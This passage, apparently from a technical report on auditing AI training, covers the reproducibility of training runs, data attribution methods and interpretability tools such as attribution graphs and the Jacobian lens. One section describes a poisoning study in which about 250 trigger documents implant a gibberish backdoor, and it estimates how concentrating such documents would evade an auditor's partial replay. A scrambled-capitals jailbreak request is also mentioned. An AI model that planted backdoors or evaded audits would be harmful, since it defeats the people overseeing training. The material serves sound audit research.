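No frontier model combines DeepSeek's scale with the openness of OPEN-1B. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 2,500 times as many as OPEN-1B. One H100 working at the speed of the OPEN-1B replay would need about 6,000 years to repeat them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

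A single step would also be hard to replay at home. Even at half a byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100 GPU. An auditor would have to load them piece by piece or rent a cluster.

Hatta concludes from the work on deterministic inference and reinforcement learning that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. DeepSeek's report supports this for a company that repeats its own training. Outsiders face another obstacle, because companies don't publish what a replay requires. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the final weights but the data and methods are partly undisclosed. Without the exact data and a checkpoint saved during training, nobody outside DeepSeek can replay even one step, even with deterministic kernels. For closed models such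 as GPT and Claude, outsiders don't have the final weights either.

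## Tracing learned weights back to training data and chance

An exact replay of a training run shows that certain data, code and random numbers produced certain weights, but not which of the data gave the model a particular trait. Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of running shoe, and its training data included ten thousand pages about running shoes. To find out which pages are responsible, an auditor has to know what the model would have done without them, and replaying the original run doesn't show this.

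The direct way to test whether particular pages shaped a model's weights is to remove them and train again. Training OPEN-1B took 48 GPUs almost a month, so nobody can retrain even a small model for every document. Data attribution methods are meant to estimate the result without retraining. Chance complicates both approaches, because any change to the data also slightly alters the course of training, and small differences can grow.

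### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much tiny differences in weights grow during training. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and controlled every source of randomness. It classified 90.0% of the test images correctly. Then they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount its 32-bit format allows, such as from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313, and trained again. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy was 90.12%, close to the original's.

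The models had similar scores but made different mistakes. The team repeated the experiment 100 times, altering a randomly chosen weight each time, and pairs of finished models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. Since each model got about 10% of the images wrong, the other model in a pair avoided up to half of its mistakes. Models that started from completely different random weights disagreed on 10.7%, so changing a single bit had nearly as much effect as changing all the starting weights. When the only variation was the order in which Nvidia's cuDNN library added numbers, the models disagreed on 10.5%. A small language model showed the same pattern.

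Computer arithmetic alone doesn't cause the instability. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, which has no intermediate layers, none of its test predictions changed. The instability appeared when they added a single intermediate layer.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when during training a small change matters most. They trained a 20-layer image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, and altered one copy slightly. Both copies then finished training with the same data in the same order. To compare the results, the team blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how much worse the blends performed:

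barrier = the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of ℓ(αθ + (1 - α)θ′) - [αℓ(θ) + (1 - α)ℓ(θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are the weights of the two finished models, ℓ is the loss, and α is the share of the first model in the blend. If training led both models to essentially the same solution, the blends work about as well as the originals and the barrier is near zero. A high barrier means training led them to separate solutions.

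Changing a single weight at the start of training created a barrier between the two copies, even though the change was smaller than ordinary hardware rounding noise. The same disturbances had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a disturbance about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any visible effect. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barrier, so the copies probably weren't the same network with its neurons in a different order. Test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% in every setting the team tested.

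This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's earlier study, in which accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began only after 50 of the 500 passes. But they let the randomness continue to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. Also, two models with no barrier between them can still answer individual examples differently.

More training does not always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model OLMo-1B on mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints at different stages of its original training, and found that later checkpoints could be more sensitive to small changes than earlier ones.

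### What varies between language models trained alike

Training a large language model several times to see what varies is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, giving ten random seeds at each of five sizes. It concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The overall loss varies little between training runs. For 300-million-parameter models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either cause alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, much as in the image classifiers. If the two acted independently, their combined standard deviation should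 have been about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each setting had only five models.

Scores on particular tests can vary much more. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds varied greatly in benchmark accuracy, even when they all read the same data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across benchmarks, but their grammar test scores spanned 1.6 points. The larger models in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.03–0.09 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 0.41–0.56 at 1.3 billion. Three seeds per setting are too few to establish a trend.

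Chance in training can affect some of a model's traits and not others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three versions of a 35-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned to reason in Greek with a different random seed. All three reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. The training data and method can explain the Greek but not this variation, because all three versions had the same data. Researchers should therefore check whether a trait appears with other seeds before attributing it to the data.

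### The influence-function formula

In the usual total loss, every training example counts once. Removing an example means reducing its count from 1 to 0. An influence function measures how fast the model's behaviour starts to change as the count begins to fall, and assumes that the rate stays the same all the way to 0. Statisticians developed the method for simpler models, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The estimate is

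change in *q* from removing *z* ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where *q* is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question, and *z* is the training example.

- **g_z** is the gradient of the example's own loss at the trained weights. It gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on each weight.
- **H**, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the total loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a pull into a movement. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place and they move little.
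- **g_q** is the gradient of *q*, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

A model with a single weight is small enough to check by hand. It predicts *y* as θx, and training picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors on four points (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5). That value is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the x², or 20/10 = 2. At x = 3 the model therefore predicts 6. To estimate its prediction without the point (2, 5):

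g_z = 2x(θx - y) = 2 × 2 × (4 - 5) = -4

H = 2 × 10 = 20

g_q = 3

estimated change = 3 × (1/20) × (-4) = -0.6

The estimate is 5.4. Retraining on the other three points gives θ = 10/6 and a prediction of 5. The same calculation for each of the points gives:

| Point removed | Estimated prediction at x = 3 | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6.3 | 6.33 |
| (1, 3) | 5.7 | 5.67 |
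| (2, 3) | 6.6 | 7 |
| (2, 5) | 5.4 | 5 |

The formula gives the correct direction for every change but underestimates its size, because it uses the curvature from before the removal. In this model, the true change equals the estimate divided by 1 - h, where *h* is the removed point's share of the curvature. Each point at x = 2 supplies 40% of the curvature, and each point at x = 1 supplies 10%. With a million similar points, each share would be tiny and the estimate almost exact.

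### Why the estimate weakens in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss forms a single bowl and that training has reached the bottom, so that removing an example shifts the bottom only a little. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and training usually stops before it reaches the bottom of one. In some directions the loss is flat, so H has no inverse, and in others it may curve downwards. The formula also ignores the order of the training examples.

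The size of H is another problem. For 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it or compress the gradients. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied one such approximation, EK-FAC, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Checking the results by repeatedly retraining models of that size would take too much computation.

When researchers check these approximations, they often find them inaccurate. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, found that existing methods' predictions correlated only weakly with the results of retraining an image classifier, and were no better than random guessing for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting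 the data.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom start by separating the effect of data from the effect of chance. If retraining can give a different model each time, the expected error of any prediction has two parts:

average squared error = (prediction - average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

The variance comes from random seeds and nondeterministic arithmetic, so no analysis of the data can reduce it. Fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness makes the variance zero. The question then becomes how this particular model would have turned out with different data. This kind of attribution therefore requires training that can be repeated exactly, which also makes it possible to audit a run.

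The MAGIC method follows each example's effect through the actual training updates. If training of the one-weight model stops early, after two gradient steps from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.025, each step changes θ to 0.5θ + 1, so θ goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5. In the first step, the point (2, 5) pushes θ up by 0.5. The second step halves that push to 0.25, and the point adds another 0.3. Its total effect is 0.55, so the method predicts that θ would be 0.95 without it.

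Repeating the two steps without the example gives 0.85. The Hessian formula, applied at θ = 1.5, predicts 1.1. Following the updates is more accurate here because the Hessian formula assumes that training has finished. Following the updates still leaves some error because it assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the example's count.

In a large model, it is more efficient to work backwards from the behaviour of interest:

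1. At the final weights, the software computes how the loss on a test question depends on each weight.
2. It reloads the model's state and the batch of text from the last training step, and computes how much each example in the batch affected that loss through the update.
3. It works out how the loss depends on the weights as they were before the update.
4. It repeats this for each earlier step and adds up every example's contributions.

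Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm saves storage by keeping only a few of these states and recomputing the rest. In practice, each test question takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as the original training, so a thousand questions would take as much as thousands of training runs.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this cost by combining questions. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the influences on a weighted mixture of many questions. They choose a few mixtures that capture most of the information and use them to estimate the influences on each question. Their methods outperformed the existing alternatives on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

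MAGIC also needs training to be smooth: a small change in how much a training example counts must not make its effect vary wildly. Standard training often isn't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary steps usually make the rest of training smooth enough. The method then can't account for the data used in those first steps. In the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, small changes mattered most at the start of training.

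### Scoring attribution against retraining

The standard score for attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove a random portion of the training data, often 1%, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test question. They repeat this with many different portions. The LDS is the rank correlation between the recorded losses and the attribution method's predictions. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models in the right order, and a score of 0 is no better than random guessing.

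When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B and 0.96 on the image classifier, where existing methods scored 0.25. Its accuracy fell when they removed more, up to 20%. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it did not trace where most of the model's knowledge came from.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried to cover a whole training run from random weights, using the open-source version of MAGIC in the software library *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). Half of the training text was web pages and half was arithmetic in four styles: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions, and short programs. The models were trained to multiply and then add, and tested on 200 problems in the opposite order, such as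 adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3.

Attribution over the full run of an 86-million-parameter model failed. The numbers grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards through training, which compounds over 30,518 steps to a factor of more than 10⁵². The common 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and the scores for 44.7% of the text blocks were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth made every score finite, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was only 0.17 and 0.22 for two seeds.

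The analysis worked well over shorter stretches of training. On a 152-million-parameter model, four stretches of 100 steps scored between 0.86 and 0.99. In one test on the smaller model, the score fell to -0.08 when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, although the batch size had also changed. Even the successful analyses can't explain a trait that built up over the entire run, because each covered only 100 steps.

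Good scores for individual blocks of text also applied only to a single training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one (correlations between -0.01 and 0.09). The ranking of the four styles was much more consistent. Worked examples and single facts were over-represented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

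The team then removed one style at a time and resumed training from the point where the skill was beginning to appear. Without worked examples, the models solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team removed the same amount of text at random. Removing the single facts lowered the number solved to 126, and removing either of the other styles made little difference. Worked examples have the same layout as the test problems, so the models may have needed them partly to learn the format. Still, the same kinds of text were important across runs, although the importance of particular passages varied.

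EK-FAC has been applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but the largest models whose pretraining attribution scores have been checked by retraining are hundreds of times smaller. *Under the Influence* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations on language-model pretraining data for not verifying that high-scoring examples are related to the behaviour. Its test compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without the texts that should teach a given property. If only the first model acquires the property, those texts were its source, and the attribution method should find them.

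### Matching text is not attribution

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) performs the simpler task of finding passages in the training data that contain the same words as the model's answer. It searches trillions of tokens using an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow. This places identical phrases next to each other, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the answer.

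A match shows that the model could have been trained on the phrase, but not that its answer would have been different without it. If thousands of pages name Canberra as the capital of Australia, removing any one of them will probably not change the model's answer. Yet all of them match, and together they may be the reason the model answers correctly. A method that considers one document at a time can therefore miss the combined effect of many similar documents.

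The tool can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming a program's variables breaks long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study the moral judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision.

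Word matching is still a serious rival to influence functions for fact tracing, which *TRAK* (2023) defines as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a given fact. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a standard keyword-search formula beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. The paper's own benchmark uses invented facts, which a model can learn only from documents the researchers wrote, because nobody can be sure where a model learned a real fact.

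### A behaviour that 250 documents can implant

The clearest link between a small part of the training data and a behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers planted the data themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added documents in which a rare trigger phrase came just before a string of random tokens. An attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

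About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

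The researchers trained three models with different seeds for each setting, and the backdoor didn't depend on a particular seed. Almost nothing else in the training text contains the trigger, so the other data neither teach the behaviour nor counteract it. This also makes the behaviour easier to trace than emergent misalignment, in which narrow training examples change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. But the researchers knew the trigger in advance, and an auditor who doesn't know it may never see the behaviour that needs tracing.

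If a trainer secretly adds such documents, the chance of catching them with a partial replay depends on how they are spread across training steps. Suppose the trainer added 250 of them to OPEN-1B's run, each in a different one of its 80,957 steps. An auditor who recomputed a random 1% of the steps would have a 92% chance of recomputing at least one that contains such a document. If all 250 were in a single step, which could easily hold them, the chance would fall to 1%, though the backdoor might then not survive the rest of training.

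## Tracing behaviour back to learned weights

An auditor who found the 250 documents behind a backdoor would still not know which weights detect the trigger or how they make the model output gibberish. Anyone can run a prompt through an open-weight model and save every activation, the number that a part of the network outputs at a given moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and activations. This would be fairly easy if each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, had a single function.

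### Three concepts in two neurons

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to represent cats, taxes and Norway, and each concept has its own pair of activations:

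cats = (1, 0)

taxes = (-0.5, 0.87)

Norway = (-0.5, -0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adds the products. For a text about cats, the activations are (1, 0), and the results are 1 for cats and -0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Many networks set negative results to zero, which here correctly leaves only the result for cats. A text about cats and taxes gives (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts register at half strength. If all three concepts occur together, the activations cancel out and all three results are zero. This method works as long as few concepts occur at once, as is the case in most text.

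Switching off the first neuron to find out what it does would disturb all three concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks learn similar arrangements on their own when the things they have to represent rarely occur together.

### Replacing neurons with features

The useful unit is therefore a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons. Researchers find directions by training a second network that has far more features than the model has neurons, but can use only a few at a time to account for the model's activations. The older version, a sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations themselves. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input, so it can stand in for the part's computation.

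Transcoders replace the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which contain the model's neurons and process each token separately. MLPs alternate with attention, and both read from the residual stream, an array of numbers for each token, and add their results to it. The cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built at Anthropic has features that read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

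a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The matrix E_ℓ measures how strongly each feature is present, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The D matrices turn the features that remain into ŷ_ℓ, a prediction of the MLP's output. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty for active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it mainly discourages having many features active at once.

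For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues also estimated how much GPU time outsiders would need to train transcoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours, or more than five months.

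Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. The labels are often too coarse or wrong. The team could check some labels for two-digit addition by plotting a feature's activity on all 10,000 problems. One feature labelled "the sum ends in 5" turned out to respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same check isn't possible for a feature about Texas, because nobody can list every text it might respond to.

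### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or through a memorized association between the two cities.

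The first task is to rebuild the model's computation on this one prompt out of features. Since the features don't reproduce the MLPs exactly, the researchers add the difference back as fixed numbers, called error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the divisors used in normalization. The rebuilt version then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

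edge from *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.3, the edge from the first to the second is 0.6. All the edges into a feature add up exactly to its total input.

An attribution graph shows these edges between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so software removes the less important ones. It scales the edges entering each node so that their sizes add up to 1, stores them in a matrix *A*, and adds up the influence along paths of every length:

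B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I - A)⁻¹ - I

A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and so on. By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

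The graph describes the rebuilt version, which may work differently from the real model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the features' activity in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
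| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a second prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas. Swapping in these features is the most convincing of the tests, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. Features for places other than American states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

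The other tests give weaker evidence than they appear to. Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, a value that may never occur in normal use. Their software also holds the MLP outputs at precomputed values in the layers where it applies a change, which almost guarantees that the direct effects will match the graph. Only the effects further downstream, especially those on the model's output, give independent evidence.

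Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, by switching off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' estimates. But when the researchers made the same change in the rebuilt version and the original, the results differed somewhat one layer later, and the difference grew with every further layer. An attribution graph is thus more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

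### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Each graph covers only one output token. At three hours per token, a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

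The error nodes measure part of what is missing. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the importance-weighted input to the nodes. Gaps accumulate along a path, so if each step explains 80% of its input, two steps together explain 64%. Only 61% of the influence in this graph could be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Without error correction, the research model's features produced the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded easy cases, where the original model was at least 80% confident.

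Errors sometimes hide the part of the computation that researchers want to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text, but a safety auditor is likely to be most interested in unusual prompts like this one.

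Attention is a larger gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the researchers fixed the attention pattern in advance. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information flowing from the letter B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

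An attention score comes from multiplying two arrays, one from each token, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) does this, adding a step that was missing from attribution graphs. The graphs become much more complicated as a result. With 235 active features on each token, every pair of tokens has about 55,000 feature pairs, and the model has many attention heads.

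An attribution graph includes only active features, so it can miss features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. A graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan would therefore leave them out. The researchers discovered their role by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

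Even a graph without these gaps would not lead all the way to the model's own weights. The transcoder bypasses the MLPs, so many connections in the graph depend on weights that Anthropic trained afterwards to imitate the MLPs. It is also hard to derive general rules from these weights. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the connections between features that hold for every prompt, and found many strong ones between features that never occurred together in their data. These are probably a side effect of superposition. The connections were much easier to interpret when the team looked only at features involved in addition.

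Since May 2025, people outside Anthropic have been able to build these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for open-weight models. The library needs an already trained transcoder, and it can also change features to test the resulting graph.

### Reading concepts with the model's own weights

A method published in July 2026 needs no stand-in for the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They make a small change to the residual stream at one token and layer, and calculate how it would alter the last layer's residual stream at that token and the later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ. They can then turn any activation h_ℓ into scores for the whole vocabulary:

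scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here norm is the model's usual normalization, and W_U is the matrix that turns its last layer's output into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring words are those that this activation would make the model more likely to output at some point, in an average context.

When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. When the team swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

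This resembles the test with Texas and California, but Gurnee and colleagues repeated it on 50 two-step questions and measured how often it worked. The swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also considered whether the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should work in the same layers. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, so the model apparently used the animal before it had computed the number.

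The team also tested whether these word directions are special. They measured the average activation for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, which fell to 6% when the team stopped the remainder from re-creating the word directions in later layers.

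The lens covers a narrow part of the model's activity. Combinations of word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The basic method handles only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. The lens also shows that the model represents a spider, but not which weights produced that representation from "spins webs".

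An auditor also cannot conclude much from a word's absence. Claude can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires some measure of their length, but the lens showed numbers only when the team asked a question about the line's length. In another test, the team gave the model a Spanish passage and a question about it, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question's tokens. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

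Readouts for open models are available online, and *J-Space*, an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of these models. Outsiders can therefore check the method more easily than they can check results that depend on access to Claude.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Another option is to build a network that is easier to trace. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

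To find the circuit for a simple task, the team removed as many parts of the model as possible while preserving its performance on that task. They replaced each removed part with its average activation. One task was to close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task used one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

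These circuits consist of the model's own weights, with no transcoder and no error nodes. On average, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits the same procedure found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Some were simple enough for the team to predict the model's mistakes. One circuit estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text, and the team correctly predicted that longer text would dilute the average and cause errors.

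A sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and models in commercial use have thousands of times as many. Studying a sparse model explains only that model unless it can be connected to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues tried making such a connection to help explain an existing ordinary model, but these results are preliminary.

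### Turning an explanation into a proof

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove something about its performance without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using networks with a single attention layer that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists to check.

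The explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified version of the proof shows how this saves work. Suppose the attention score of the largest number always exceeds the other three by at least *s*. The share of attention it receives is then

share ≥ 1 / (1 + 3e⁻ˢ)

For *s* = 5, the share is at least 98%. If the copying step is strong enough for a 98% share to decide the output, the answer is right for every list that satisfies the assumption. Apart from the effect of position, the scores depend on the last number in the list and the number receiving attention. Checking the assumption means comparing every pair of candidate numbers for each possible last number, a total of at most 64³ (about 262,000) cases.

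The team tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. But no explanation fits the weights perfectly, so a proof has to assume that all the small leftover differences add up in the most harmful way. Through several layers, this soon makes the guarantee useless.

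Two later studies extended the approach. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The resulting proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) dealt with an MLP, which the original networks didn't have. All of these networks are tiny compared with practical language models, and the leftover differences are likely to be a much greater problem at that scale.

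### Several explanations for the same network

Different explanations of how a network works can pass the same tests. Imagine a network that outputs yes when exactly one of two switches is on. Its left half computes whether at least one switch is on but not both, and its right half computes whether only the first is on or only the second. Each half adds 1 to a total if its condition is met, and the network outputs yes if the total is above 0.5. A researcher who deletes the right half will find that the network still gives the correct answer for all four switch settings, and may conclude that it works by the first method. Another researcher who deletes the left half will have equally good evidence for the second method.

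A single circuit can also have more than one meaning. Suppose a unit is on only when both of its inputs are on. It computes "A and B" if "on" stands for true, but "A or B" if "on" stands for false. We cannot tell from the activations which reading is right.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on logical functions like the one with the two switches, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and searched for them inside the network, several fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in different places.

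*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem with the interchange test, the standard way to check whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. A researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another prompt. The output should then change as the algorithm requires. The test requires a map from activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

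They demonstrated this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Untrained models can't do this, yet with a complicated enough map the models scored 100% on the interchange test. As long as different prompts produce different activations, the map can identify the prompt and compute whatever the algorithm needs.

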